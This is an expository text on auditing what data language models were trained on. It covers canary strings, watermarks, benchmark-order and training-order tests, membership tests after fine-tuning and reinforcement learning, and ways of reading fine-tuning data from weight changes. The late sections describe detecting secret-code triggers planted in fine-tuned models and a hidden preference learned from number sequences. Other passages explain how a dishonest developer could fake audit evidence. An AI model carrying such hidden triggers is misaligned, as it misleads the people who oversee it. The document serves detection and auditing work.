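A coin flip chooses between two alternatives. The same reasoning gives much stronger evidence when the choice is among a thousand. Suppose Harrow plans to put a sample chapter on its website:

1. It generates 1,000 random strings of the same length and form.
2. It draws one of them at random, hides it in the code of the web page, and never publishes the other 999. The hidden string is the canary.
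3. When Tarn releases its model, Harrow calculates the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest.

Suppose Tarn never trained on the page. Its model would then be the same whichever string Harrow had drawn. Leaving ties aside, the model ranks exactly one of the 1,000 strings first, and the chance that Harrow happened to draw that string is 1 in 1,000. If the canary does rank first, the p-value is therefore 0.001. More generally, if Harrow flags the model whenever the canary is among the top k of N equally likely strings,

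false-positive rate ≤ k / N

This holds for any model that is independent of the draw, so Harrow doesn't need to know about Tarn's other data or methods, or train a reference model. A model might happen to give one string an unusually low loss, as in the example with losses of 0 and 1, but Harrow is unlikely to have drawn that string. Zhang and colleagues credit the ranking method to earlier work by Carlini and others. Meeus and colleagues had also proposed hiding such strings in documents as "copyright traps", though without this way of limiting false positives.

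The guarantee requires a truly random draw and a canary that doesn't affect anything else in the training data. A hero's name fails the second condition, but a meaningless string in the code of a web page should usually meet it, because hardly anyone will read the string. Harrow must also report all its tests. If it planted 50 canaries and Tarn used none of them, the chance that at least one would rank first by luck is about 5%.

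The derivation doesn't establish how often the test succeeds when Tarn did train on the page. If one exposure puts a canary first 5% of the time, a first place has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.001, or 50. Any other result has a ratio of 0.95 / 0.999, which would lower Harrow's probability that Tarn trained on the page only from 50% to 49%. A single canary can therefore provide strong evidence that a page was used but almost none that it was excluded.

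Harrow could improve its chances by planting many canaries and pooling the results. If it drew 100 independently and Tarn used none of them, about half should rank in the top half of their lists, and the chance of 60 or more doing so is about 3%. Pooling canaries doesn't require the search for matching documents that caused so much trouble for dataset inference.

A canary shows that the developer trained on the page that carried it, or on a copy of that page. But Tarn might strip out hidden code when it cleans its data and still train on the chapter, and Harrow can't add canaries to books it has already sold.

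### Canaries from an auditor

An auditor could also supply canaries before an attested run begins, though this is an inference from Zhang and colleagues' test, not something they propose. The auditor would draw the strings and publish a hash of the complete lists with the chosen strings marked, which would prevent the auditor from changing the lists after seeing the results. The auditor would then insert the chosen strings into some of Tarn's declared files, and the attested program would hash the files as usual.

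If the canaries later ranked high in the released model, this would be evidence that the run read those files and that the released weights came from that run. The test might still work after Tarn had fine-tuned or compressed the model, even though the hash of the weights would no longer match. Someone who had only stolen a signing key could not produce this result.

Tarn itself could, however, because it has the files. Random strings are easy to find in ordinary text, so a dishonest developer could collect them and briefly train any model on them. The coin-flipped medical articles are harder to cheat with, because Tarn would have to train its model on the chosen articles to make it assign higher probability to them, and that is what Tarn claimed to have done.

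Neither method can establish completeness. Tarn could add a million undeclared novels to the run and the canaries would probably still rank high.

### Marking the text itself

A watermark is part of the text's wording, so a developer is less likely to remove it by accident than a canary, which sits beside the text. In Zhang and colleagues' method, a random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and software that writes or rewrites the text slightly favours the green ones. A model that trains on enough of this text will tend to favour them too. The owner can then count the green tokens in the model's output and calculate how likely such a count would be by chance.

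In one example, a passage contains 28 green tokens when ordinary writing would have about nine. This would happen by chance about 7 times in 100 trillion. The count is excellent evidence that the passage carries the watermark, but it is evidence that the model was trained on watermarked text only if the model didn't copy the pattern from a marked text in its prompt.

Zhang and colleagues report that other researchers could detect training with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text carried a watermark. That is a very large share for a publisher to supply. If Tarn trained on a trillion tokens, 5% would be 50 billion, while 1,000 novels of 130,000 tokens each would make up only 0.013%. Harrow's authors might also object to watermarking software choosing their words.

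*SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) proposes less intrusive marks, including rare words, invented phrases, unusual word order and identifiers in code comments. It reports an AUC of 0.892, or 0.864 if the developer paraphrases everything. These figures come from 36,000 simulated trials, and Weinberg did not train or test a language model. The simulations draw scores from a normal distribution and raise the mean by an assumed amount when the simulated model has trained on the marks. The results therefore mostly reflect the assumed size of the effect.

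*SIGIL* also compares the marked phrases with "matched controls". This comparison has the matching problem that canaries were meant to solve, unless the owner chose the marks at random from the same list as the controls.

### The order of a benchmark

Sometimes published data already contains the random choice. The questions in a benchmark often have no natural order, but the public file must list them in some order. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) test whether a model assigns a higher probability to that order than to others. If every order was equally likely when the creators made the file (a property called exchangeability), then for a model that wasn't trained on the file, the published order should be no more likely than any other to get the highest probability.

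The basic version shuffles the questions many times and calculates the probability that the model gives to each version of the file:

p = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. Much lower values would need far more shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also divide the file into about 50 blocks. Within each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order. They use a t-test to check whether the average difference across blocks is above zero.

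"Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models" reports a trial of its test on a model with 1.4 billion weights. The model was trained on about 20 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, with ten benchmarks of around 1,000 questions each added between one and 100 times. The test gave p-values close to zero for benchmarks that appeared at least ten times, and sometimes detected one that appeared only twice. An audit of four public models found little sign of widespread contamination.

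*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of models across many languages, applied the same test to models with about 7 billion weights, with different results. At a threshold of 0.001, the test flagged several multilingual benchmarks in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. These results depend on the published order being arbitrary. Oren and colleagues guaranteed this in their own experiment by shuffling the benchmarks before training. They also warn that a model may assign higher probability to some orders for reasons other than training on the benchmark, such as when duplicate questions are next to each other.

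An auditor could use this test to check Tarn's claim that it excluded a benchmark. A developer can defeat the test by shuffling the questions before training, so a negative result is only weak evidence that the benchmark was excluded. The test doesn't work for novels, because any good model would assign a higher probability to the chapters in their natural order, even without training on the book.

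### Recitation as evidence

A publisher may find it more convincing to show that the model can recite its text. Zhang and colleagues treat this as another rank test. If a prompt could reasonably lead to a great many continuations, a model that never trained on the text is unlikely to produce the real one. Assuming that all the plausible continuations are about equally likely,

false-positive rate ≲ number of prompts tried / number of plausible continuations

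If Harrow tried 100 prompts and each had a million plausible continuations, the false-positive rate would be about 1 in 10,000. Nobody can count the plausible continuations, and they aren't equally likely, so this estimate is less exact than the rule for canaries. It still explains why researchers look for long, distinctive passages and use short prompts. After "1 2 3 4", a model can produce "5 6 7 8" without having memorised any particular document.

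The test also detects very little, as Hayes and colleagues showed with their recitation results. If Tarn's model recites a page of a novel, the page probably appeared many times in its data.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested whether a model that recites a text must have been trained on it. They first trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights did so in 151,598 cases. They then deleted these 50-token passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which Zhang and colleagues say an outsider cannot do.

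The new models could still complete up to 40% of the passages. When Liu and colleagues instead deleted any stretch of text that shared at least five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, the share fell to about 1%. This stricter deletion removed about 31% of the training data, compared with about 0.05% for the exact deletion.

Liu and colleagues found near-copies elsewhere in the original data for every randomly chosen passage they investigated, so the models hadn't produced the missing text from scratch. Many near-copies came from web pages that repeat a template, such as surname histories in which only the surname changes. The passages that survived the strictest deletion were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

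Liu and colleagues got the 40% figure by testing passages that the first model could already complete, which favoured templates and widely copied text, and by asking for only 25 tokens. It therefore isn't a false-positive rate for novels. Reproducing a page of distinctive fiction would be much stronger evidence that the text had reached the model in some form.

### What counts as a member

Whether a text was "in" the training data depends on what counts as the same text. Liu and colleagues use a common definition, under which a text is a member if the training data contains at least one of its n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens). This definition excludes a near-copy with a small change every 20 tokens if n is 50, and includes a great many unrelated documents if n is 5.

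Liu and colleagues also show that a developer can exploit any reasonable choice of n. They took recent texts that were very unlikely to be in the models' training data, including part of a newspaper article, and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. They replaced tokens with random ones at short intervals in some versions and switched the case of letters in others. No version shared an n-gram with the original. After brief fine-tuning on these versions, the models could often reproduce the original text. Even a model with 0.5 billion weights could do so when about half the tokens had been replaced.

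This matters for Tarn's claim that it excluded Harrow's novels. Suppose a trusted program searches the declared files, finds no run of 20 tokens from the novels, and signs that result. Harrow then gets the model to recite a page. Both results could be correct, because the files might include a fan site that quoted the page with small errors frequent enough to break up every 20-token match. The recitation would show that the text reached the model, even though the files held no intact copy.

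A claim of exclusion should include its matching rule, such as "no run of 20 or more tokens from these novels appears in the declared files". Harrow can then judge whether the rule covers the kind of use it cares about. A shorter minimum run would catch more altered copies but would also make Tarn remove more unrelated text.

No matching rule can exclude deliberate disguise. Liu and colleagues attribute this weakness to the definition ignoring the information used to prepare the data. Only someone who had the original could have made the damaged versions. They don't discuss attestation, but it follows that a signed record of data preparation could help where a search of the final files fails, because the auditor could examine the program that made those files.

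### The order of the training data

Developers usually shuffle their data before training, so the order of the data is random in almost every run. Language models tend to remember text seen later in training better than text seen earlier, so this order leaves a trace in the final weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the random order to test whether one model derives from another.

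The tester takes a random sample of sequences from the training data and notes when each one appeared. For each sequence, the tester calculates the log-probability under the tested model and subtracts the log-probability under a reference model that did not train in this order. The test statistic is the rank correlation between these differences and the positions in the training order:

ρ = rank correlation of (ln p_tested − ln p_reference) with position

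If the model has nothing to do with the recorded run, the expected correlation is zero, because the shuffle was random. This is true whatever the data contains. For n sequences, the p-value comes from

t = ρ × √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but the sample can be very large. A correlation of 0.01 gives t = 3.2 with 100,000 sequences, for a p-value of about 0.0008. With a million sequences, t is 10 and the p-value is below 10⁻²².

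Kuditipudi and colleagues compared several models with the recorded orders of two Pythia datasets, the original Pile and the deduplicated Pile. The table gives the p-values.

| Tested model | Order of original Pile | Order of deduplicated Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, original | 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.15 |
| Pythia 12B, original | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸⁴ | 0.95 |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated | 0.96 | 5.4 × 10⁻²³ |
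| Pythia 12B, deduplicated | 0.93 | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁸ |
| Pythia 2.8B, labelled deduplicated | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.91 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23 | 0.13 |

A test on final weights has contradicted a public record of a model's training data. The documentation for the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights says that EleutherAI trained it on the deduplicated Pile, but its weights clearly match the order of the original Pile. Kuditipudi and colleagues think the published model is probably mislabelled. This might explain why Duan and colleagues found that tests on a Pythia model of that size performed near chance throughout its training. If they used the mislabelled model, they would have looked up its "recent" documents in the wrong order.

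The trace often survives further training. Across more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. In three of those six, fine-tuning had also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary pretraining text. In another test, a Pythia checkpoint from step 70,000 remained identifiable after 70,000 more steps of pretraining.

A suitable reference model makes a large difference to the p-value. In a separate comparison using 20 million tokens, the deduplicated Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights gave a p-value of 0.21 without a reference and 0.008 with Llama 3 as the reference. The p-value was 8 × 10⁻²⁰ when the reference was the original Pythia model of the same size, which had trained on nearly the same data in a different order.

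The test takes little computation compared with LiRA. Scoring a million 64-token sequences on a model of this size takes about 75 minutes on one graphics processor. The tester doesn't need exact probabilities. On an OLMo model with 7 billion weights, Kuditipudi and colleagues sampled one next token for each of three million prompts, checked whether it matched the training data, and still got a p-value of 0.00016.

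### Connecting the weights to a recorded order

Kuditipudi and colleagues designed the test for developers who suspect that someone has copied their model. Applying it to attested runs is an inference, but it suits the claim of origin well. If Tarn's record contains the random seed for the shuffle, an auditor with the declared files can reconstruct the order of the training data and check whether the released weights reflect it. Unlike comparing hashes, this can work after fine-tuning. It could also expose a forged record, because an invented order would not correlate with the weights even if the record's signature were valid.

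Tarn might not want to give the auditor all its files. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose only part of the training order, such as the relative positions of Wikipedia articles. That would be enough for the test if the sample were large, and Tarn could keep its licensed data private.

The auditor must be sure that Tarn fixed the training order before training. Otherwise, Tarn could take an unrelated model, sort the declared documents by how well the model predicts them, and record the result as the training order. This would produce an extremely strong but meaningless correlation. Requiring the order to come from a seed makes this much harder. Tarn could probably find a seed with a p-value of about 0.0001 by trying 10,000 of them, but it could not reach 10⁻⁶⁰ this way. Publishing a commitment to the seed before the run, or deriving the seed from the dataset,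 would limit the search further.

A match also doesn't show that the record is complete. Suppose Tarn trained on Harrow's novels along with the 12,000 declared files, then left the novels out of the record. The declared documents would still be in the correct relative order, so the test would give almost the same result. The test also needs too many sequences to be useful for checking a single novel.

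A missing correlation is harder to interpret. In the OLMo 2 mid-training experiment, early and late documents left almost equal traces, so an order test on that stage might find nothing even if the record were true. The auditor would need to show that a similar run produces a correlation before counting its absence against Tarn. The evidence against the Pythia label was much stronger because other Pythia models showed the expected trace, and the mislabelled model's weights matched a different order.

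## Finding fine-tuning data, declared or not

Most of the tests described so far concern pretraining, but developers usually post-train a model before releasing it. Suppose Tarn turns its model into a medical chatbot and signs a second record containing the hashes of the starting weights, the post-training files and the finished chatbot. The chatbot scores highly on a medical licensing exam, and the exam board suspects that Tarn trained it on past questions. The board has the questions, so it can test whether each one was used. But a regulator who wants to know whether Tarn used any undeclared data has no texts to test, and may have only the weights from before and after post-training.

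Some kinds of post-training don't train the model to reproduce stored text, which makes tests based on loss much less useful for detecting the data involved. Otherwise, post-training data may be easier to detect than pretraining data, because there is far less of it and developers use it last, often for more than one pass.

### Why loss is a poor guide to reinforcement learning

Post-training often has three stages, one of which is supervised fine-tuning. This stage works much like pretraining, except that the data consists of questions with example answers and the training program usually computes the loss only on the answers. It makes those answers more probable.

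Direct preference optimisation trains on pairs of answers to the same question, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Since only the gap between them matters, training can succeed without making the better answer more probable than it was before.

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, needs only questions and a way to mark the results. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of answers to each question. A program gives each answer a reward, and the training program calculates

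advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

For example, suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The update then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

The model wrote all eight answers during training, so none of them is in the dataset. The question is in the dataset, but only as a prompt, and the update doesn't aim to make its words more probable. An auditor therefore has no stored text that the training directly made easier to predict. Tao, Wang and colleagues make this argument in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025). They applied the loss test, Min-K% and Min-K%++ to the answers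 of models trained this way and got average AUCs between 0.42 and 0.53.

Some questions may leave almost no trace for a test to find. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. So Tarn's record could truthfully list an exam question that had no effect on the weights.

### Tests based on the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning repeatedly rewards some lines of reasoning, which makes the model's answers less varied. This effect may be stronger for questions in the training data than for others, and two tests are designed to measure the difference.

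Tao and colleagues' test, Self-Critique, uses the entropy of each prediction, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the entropy is 0.06. If each has 50%, it is 0.69. The tester gets the model to answer a question, then shows it that answer and asks for a different solution. The tester records the entropy at every token of both answers, and compares the two sequences:

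score = cosine similarity of the sequences × (shorter length / longer length)

A high score suggests that the model reasoned in much the same way both times, despite the instruction to change. Tao and colleagues planted half the questions from four benchmarks in reinforcement-learning data and trained two models on it, each with 7 billion weights. The average AUC was 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on the other. Two of the benchmarks were mathematics competitions with only 30 questions each, so each test compared 15 planted questions with 15 others. The best AUC on these competitions was 0.72, and guessing would do at least that well about 2% of the time. The other two benchmarks were sets of generated logic puzzles, with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67.

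Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, measure variety more directly. Their test works as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. For each pair of answers, count the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other, and divide by the length of the longer answer.
3. Find each answer's distance to its nearest neighbour.
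4. Average the k smallest of these distances. A low average suggests membership.

If five answers have nearest-neighbour distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, and k is 3, the score is 0.13. The test doesn't require the model's probabilities, so the exam board could run it through an ordinary chatbot service.

Answers to unseen questions also become more alike during training, which complicates detection. Zhang, Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model for 200 steps and counted the fragments of symbolic working that recurred in at least half of the answers to a question. Between step 50 and step 200, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 for training questions and from 840 to 3,476 for unseen ones.

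Their test had an average AUC of 0.70 across eight models. On four public models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, the AUCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.76. But the non-members for these models came from different benchmarks than the members, including several sets of competition problems. A model's answers probably vary more on difficult problems, whether or not it was trained on them, so part of the score may reflect difficulty. On the other four models, which used Tao and colleagues' puzzles, the AUCs ranged more widely, from 0.57 to 0.80.

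### Questions answered by another model

Developers also build fine-tuning data by distillation. They collect questions, have a large "teacher" model write worked solutions, and train a smaller model on the results. This is supervised fine-tuning, so the smaller model's loss on the solutions should help show whether it was trained on them. But the solutions are usually private, so an outsider such as an exam board can't measure that loss even if it wrote the questions.

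Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, designed a test that needs only the question. The model answers it, always choosing the most probable next token, and the tester records the probability p of each of the first 300 tokens. Leaving out any token with a probability of exactly 1,

score = average of (1 − p)^0.6

A low score suggests that the model trained on a solution to the question, because such training tends to make a model more certain of its answer. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.9 would score 0.13, while three with probabilities of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.5 would score 0.32.

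Zhang, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights on three small collections of distilled solutions. They split each collection at random so that members and non-members were comparable. The AUC was 0.86 to 0.92 on one collection, but only 0.67 to 0.73 on the second and 0.56 to 0.65 on the third. In the best case, the test caught 47% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, a likelihood ratio of 47. Tests that used the loss on the question alone had AUCs of 0.43 to 0.57 across the three collections.

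Ordinary loss tests worked well when the tester had both the question and the solution. An auditor checking whether Tarn used its declared distillation data would have both, so wouldn't need the new test. The new test is more useful to an exam board that suspects undeclared use. Even a correct positive result would identify only the question, not the teacher model that wrote the solution.

### WildTrace and a full-sized run

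The experiments above used small or specialised datasets, often with several passes over each example. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, checked whether the tests still work when post-training is closer to normal practice. They used the version of OLMo 3 with 7 billion weights. They trained one model for each stage:

- supervised fine-tuning, with two passes over 2.15 million questions and answers
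- preference optimisation, with one pass over 260,000 pairs of answers
- reinforcement learning, with 450 steps on a set of 170,000 questions

Before each stage, they held back 250 examples from each of four kinds of task: mathematics, coding, following instructions and general questions. They then drew 250 members of each kind from the remaining training data. For reinforcement learning, they chose members only from questions whose answers had received unequal rewards, so every member could have affected the weights. If the batch size of 64 counts questions, 450 steps would cover fewer than 30,000 of the 170,000. An attested hash of that file would cover all the questions, most of which the model might never have attempted.

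The table gives AUCs averaged over the four kinds of task.

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.540 | 0.498 | 0.505 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.580 | 0.516 | 0.491 |
| Loss on the model's own answer | 0.506 | 0.508 | 0.499 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.508 |
| Self-Critique | 0.517 | 0.494 | 0.502 |

With this many examples, guessing would usually give an average between about 0.47 and 0.53. Only the loss test and Min-K%++ did better, and only after supervised fine-tuning. Min-K%++ had the best overall average, 0.529, of the 12 tests that Zhang, Liu and Wei tried. It also had the highest score on any one task, 0.618 on general questions after supervised fine-tuning, where it identified 25% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%.

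The two tests designed for reinforcement learning did no better than guessing after that stage. Their best results there were on mathematics, the subject closest to their original experiments, with AUCs of 0.571 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.524 for Self-Critique. WildTrace didn't include the distillation test, but it included a simpler related test, which uses the loss on the model's own answer. That test had reached AUCs of 0.56 to 0.85 on the small collections of distilled solutions, but only 0.506 after WildTrace's supervised fine-tuning. The distillation test might therefore also do much worse on a large, varied dataset.

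Flawed test sets probably don't explain the low scores. When Zhang, Liu and Wei fine-tuned separate models, each on one kind of task, the same test sets gave AUCs of 0.77 to 0.84 for the kind the model had trained on and close to 0.5 for the others.

Pooling could still help after supervised fine-tuning. With an AUC of 0.58, and if scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the exam board would need about 150 past questions and 150 comparable unused ones to detect training 80% of the time at a 5% false-positive rate. It may well have that many, including questions it wrote but never published. This estimate assumes that Tarn used all the past questions in supervised fine-tuning and that exam questions behave like WildTrace's general mix. If Tarn used them only in reinforcement learning, the WildTrace results give little reason to expect an effect that pooling could detect.

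### The size of the dataset

The amount of other training data seems to explain much of the gap between WildTrace and earlier work. Zhang, Liu and Wei fine-tuned the OLMo 3 base model on subsets of different sizes, always including the same members. Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.80 with 10,000 examples and five passes, but only 0.50 with 100,000 examples. Size can't be the only factor, however, because the AUC was slightly higher, at 0.54, for the full run of 2.15 million examples.

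A reference model helped most between these extremes. Subtracting the score under the starting model raised the AUC from 0.50 to 0.73 with 100,000 examples, but only from 0.80 to 0.82 with 10,000. In the full run, a reference improved the tests by at most 0.02. In the smaller runs, base models from the Qwen and Llama families worked about as well as references as the actual starting model did.

These references had not had any of the same fine-tuning. WildTrace didn't test a reference trained on nearly the same data, the kind that worked best for Banaei and colleagues. An auditor with Tarn's declared post-training data could make one by repeating the fine-tuning without the suspect questions, at a small fraction of the cost of repeating pretraining.

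Tarn's record would also show how large its dataset was and how many passes it made, so the auditor could estimate in advance whether a test was worth running. Any examples Tarn had kept back would be most useful for setting a threshold if they were the same kind of text as the suspect examples. On the model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, thresholds set with coding examples classified other coding examples correctly 72% of the time on average, compared with 67% to 69% for thresholds set with other kinds of text.

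### Working from the change in the weights

The regulator has no list of suspect texts, but it can subtract the starting weights from the finished ones. The difference is the combined effect of everything Tarn did in between, declared or not. Researchers have tried four ways of working backwards to the training data from this difference, or from the change it causes in the model's internal calculations.

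*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) searches public text for documents that would have changed the weights in a similar way to the fine-tuning. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of the training data that came from each of several known categories. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) and *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) try to identify the subject of the training data or the behaviour it produced.

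| Work | Models | Fine-tuning data | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GPT-2 medium (355 million weights); Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion) | 10,000 short texts | Substitute texts |
| Huang and colleagues | BERT-base and GPT-2 small (each under 130 million) | 5,000 examples | Shares of 3 to 10 known categories |
| *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* | Seven models (1 to 32 billion) | 33 fine-tuned models, each with a narrow aim | Subject or behaviour |
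| Goel and colleagues | Qwen3 and Gemma 3, including 4-billion-weight versions | In the news experiment, 100 stories per model | Hidden topic or shared headline |

All four approaches need the starting model. Tarn could hide undeclared training by doing it first and then giving the regulator the resulting weights as the "starting" ones, so that the subtraction would miss it. The regulator can guard against this by checking that the hash of the starting weights matches the hash of the pretraining run's output in the attested record.

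### Finding substitutes for the training data

Training on a document moves a model's weights in a particular direction. Morris and colleagues choose a set of documents that together would move the weights in the same direction as the actual change.

Choosing the documents that individually match the weight change best doesn't work well. In a model with only two weights, for example, training might change them by (4, 3), while documents A, B and C would push them by (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 1). A and B each push further in the direction of the change than C does, but together they push almost entirely on the first weight. A and C together push by (1, 1), which is much closer to the direction of the change. Morris and colleagues therefore build the set gradually, taking into account the documents already chosen. To save computing, they use only the gradients of the model's last layer and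 compress each one to 4,096 numbers. They also repeat the comparison at points on a straight line between the starting and finished weights, because a document's push changes as training proceeds.

In the main experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 medium to sort 10,000 news items from the AG News collection into four topics. They then searched 10,000 Wikipedia passages, none of them from the training data, and used the fine-tuned model to label each by topic. They chose 1,000 of these passages, trained a fresh copy of GPT-2 on them, and measured its accuracy on news.

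| Training data for the fresh copy | Accuracy on AG News |
|---|---|
| 1,000 passages with the best individual matches | 48% |
| 1,000 random passages | 65% |
| 1,000 passages chosen as a set | 80% |
| The true training data | 88% |

The chosen passages clearly carry useful information about the task, but some of that information comes from the labels, which the fine-tuned model supplied. This is probably why even random passages did fairly well. The results were weaker on two other tasks. When sorting factual articles into 14 categories, accuracy rose from 40% to 60%, compared with 88% using the true data. On film reviews, it rose from 55% to 64%, compared with 81% using the true data.

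The method finds texts that are good for teaching the task, but it doesn't recover the training documents themselves. Morris and colleagues measured how far the chosen texts were in meaning from the real training texts. For AG News, the distance was 1.07, barely less than the 1.11 for random passages. When they replaced the chosen texts with real training examples, the distance fell to 0.685.

They also tried ordinary text generation, fine-tuning Llama 3.2 on general web documents. For the version with 3 billion weights, training on the chosen texts gave a perplexity of 2.30, compared with 3.31 for random texts and 2.01 for the true data. For the version with 1 billion weights, training on texts chosen to match the weight change gave 2.61, barely better than the 2.63 from choosing the texts that were easiest to predict, which takes much less computation.

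A regulator might hope to include the real training documents in the search pool, perhaps among millions of others. Morris and colleagues mixed real documents into the pool, and both the accuracy and the distance improved as their share rose from about 10% to 90%. They didn't count how many real documents the method picked, so the results don't give the regulator an error rate for any one document. The experiments also covered only 10,000 training texts at a time. Post-training on two million varied examples would combine far more effects on the weights, many of which might cancel out.

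### Estimating the mixture

Tarn might declare that 10% of its post-training data was medical when the real figure was 40%. WARP estimates such shares without identifying any documents. Like Morris and colleagues, Huang and colleagues use points on a straight line between the starting and finished weights in place of the missing checkpoints:

point = (1 − a) × starting weights + a × finished weights

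At each of 15 values of a between 0 and 1, they take sample texts from every category and measure how strongly training on each text would push the model towards the finished weights. A category that made up much of the training data should push more strongly in that direction. They average the results by category, then convert the averages to shares with either a fixed formula or a small neural network, which first has to learn from other models fine-tuned on known mixtures.

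Huang and colleagues tested this on four text collections, treating each class as a category. For each collection, they fine-tuned models on 40 mixtures. The table gives the average error in a category's share, in percentage points.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Assume equal shares | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Count likely members from the change in loss | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| WARP with a fixed formula | 8.6 | 12.7 |
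| WARP with a trained network | 4.6 | 10.4 |

(The two WARP rows use whichever way of constructing the intermediate points gave the lowest average error.)

Huang and colleagues write that the fixed formula beats all the simpler methods, but on BERT it did worse than counting likely members. The trained network was best on both models, but its average error of 10 points on GPT-2 would be too large to check most declarations. The network might catch Tarn reporting 40% as 10%, but could not distinguish 10% from 15%.

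The method also assumes that the tester knows the full list of categories and can sample text from each. WARP must divide 100% among the listed categories, so if Tarn had secretly used novels and the list had no category for fiction, the estimate would assign their effect to other categories. Huang and colleagues leave large models and multi-stage post-training to future work, and they note that a straight line may poorly approximate training that changes its objective partway through.

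### Reading the subject

Even a rough description of the data could be useful to a regulator. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes a simple way to get one. As a model processes text, each layer produces a set of numbers, called activations, for each token. The tester runs 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through the starting model and the fine-tuned one, and records the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens of each sample. The tester then subtracts one model's activations from the other's and averages the results over all the samples, which gives one difference for each token position.

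This difference often carries information about the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web text is unrelated to it. To extract that information, the tester can insert the difference into the model's calculations and see which words the model then predicts, or add the difference repeatedly while the model writes, which pulls the text towards that subject. With a model trained on documents containing false facts about baking cakes, the first method produced words such as "Culinary", and the second made the model answer a request for a joke with text about cake-baking methods.

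To make the evaluation less subjective, the study used an AI agent based on GPT-5 to try to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning from these results. The agent could also question both models. It was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

The subject the agent finds may differ from the subject of the training documents. One of the 33 models had trained only on sequences of numbers, chosen to give it a preference for cats. The method produced words about cats, and the agent concluded that the fine-tuning concerned cats and pets. The agent was right about the change in behaviour, but its conclusion would have led a regulator to look for documents about cats that did not exist.

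Goel and colleagues train a model to describe changes to its own weights. They first make thousands of fine-tuned versions of one starting model, each with a known description. They then train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, so that any of these versions gives the right description when the adapter is attached. They hope the adapter will also work on versions it wasn't trained with.

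In one experiment, each version referred to a particular topic only if the user's message began with a secret code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on 100 others. Another model graded how closely the answers matched the true topic, from 1 to 5. The adapter averaged 4.76, while a method that asked 20 ordinary questions averaged 1.38 because the questions didn't contain the code. The adapter did nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, so it had learned more than the format of the codes.

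In the second experiment, Goel and colleagues trained each version on 100 invented news stories about the same event. The adapter then had to produce a headline that the stories never stated. It did this better than a model that summarised a story written by the fine-tuned version. The headline described what all 100 stories had in common, so it would not help a regulator identify any individual story.

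An adapter trained for one of these experiments was almost useless for the other. Most of the fine-tuned versions also differed from the starting model only in a small set of added weights. When Goel and colleagues tested versions in which fine-tuning had changed all the weights, the adapter still worked well on a 4-billion-weight Gemma model but noticeably worse on a Qwen model of the same size. A regulator would have to produce thousands of fine-tuned copies of Tarn's starting model, with descriptions that covered the kind of data Tarn might be hiding.

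### Broad fine-tuning

Tarn's chatbot would probably be harder to read than any of these models, because ordinary post-training covers many subjects. The activation study suggests that its method works because the examples in a narrow dataset all have something in common, and the model overfits to it. When the researchers removed the activation difference, the model got worse at predicting its fine-tuning data but better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the readable trace, but sometimes the model also learned the intended material less well.

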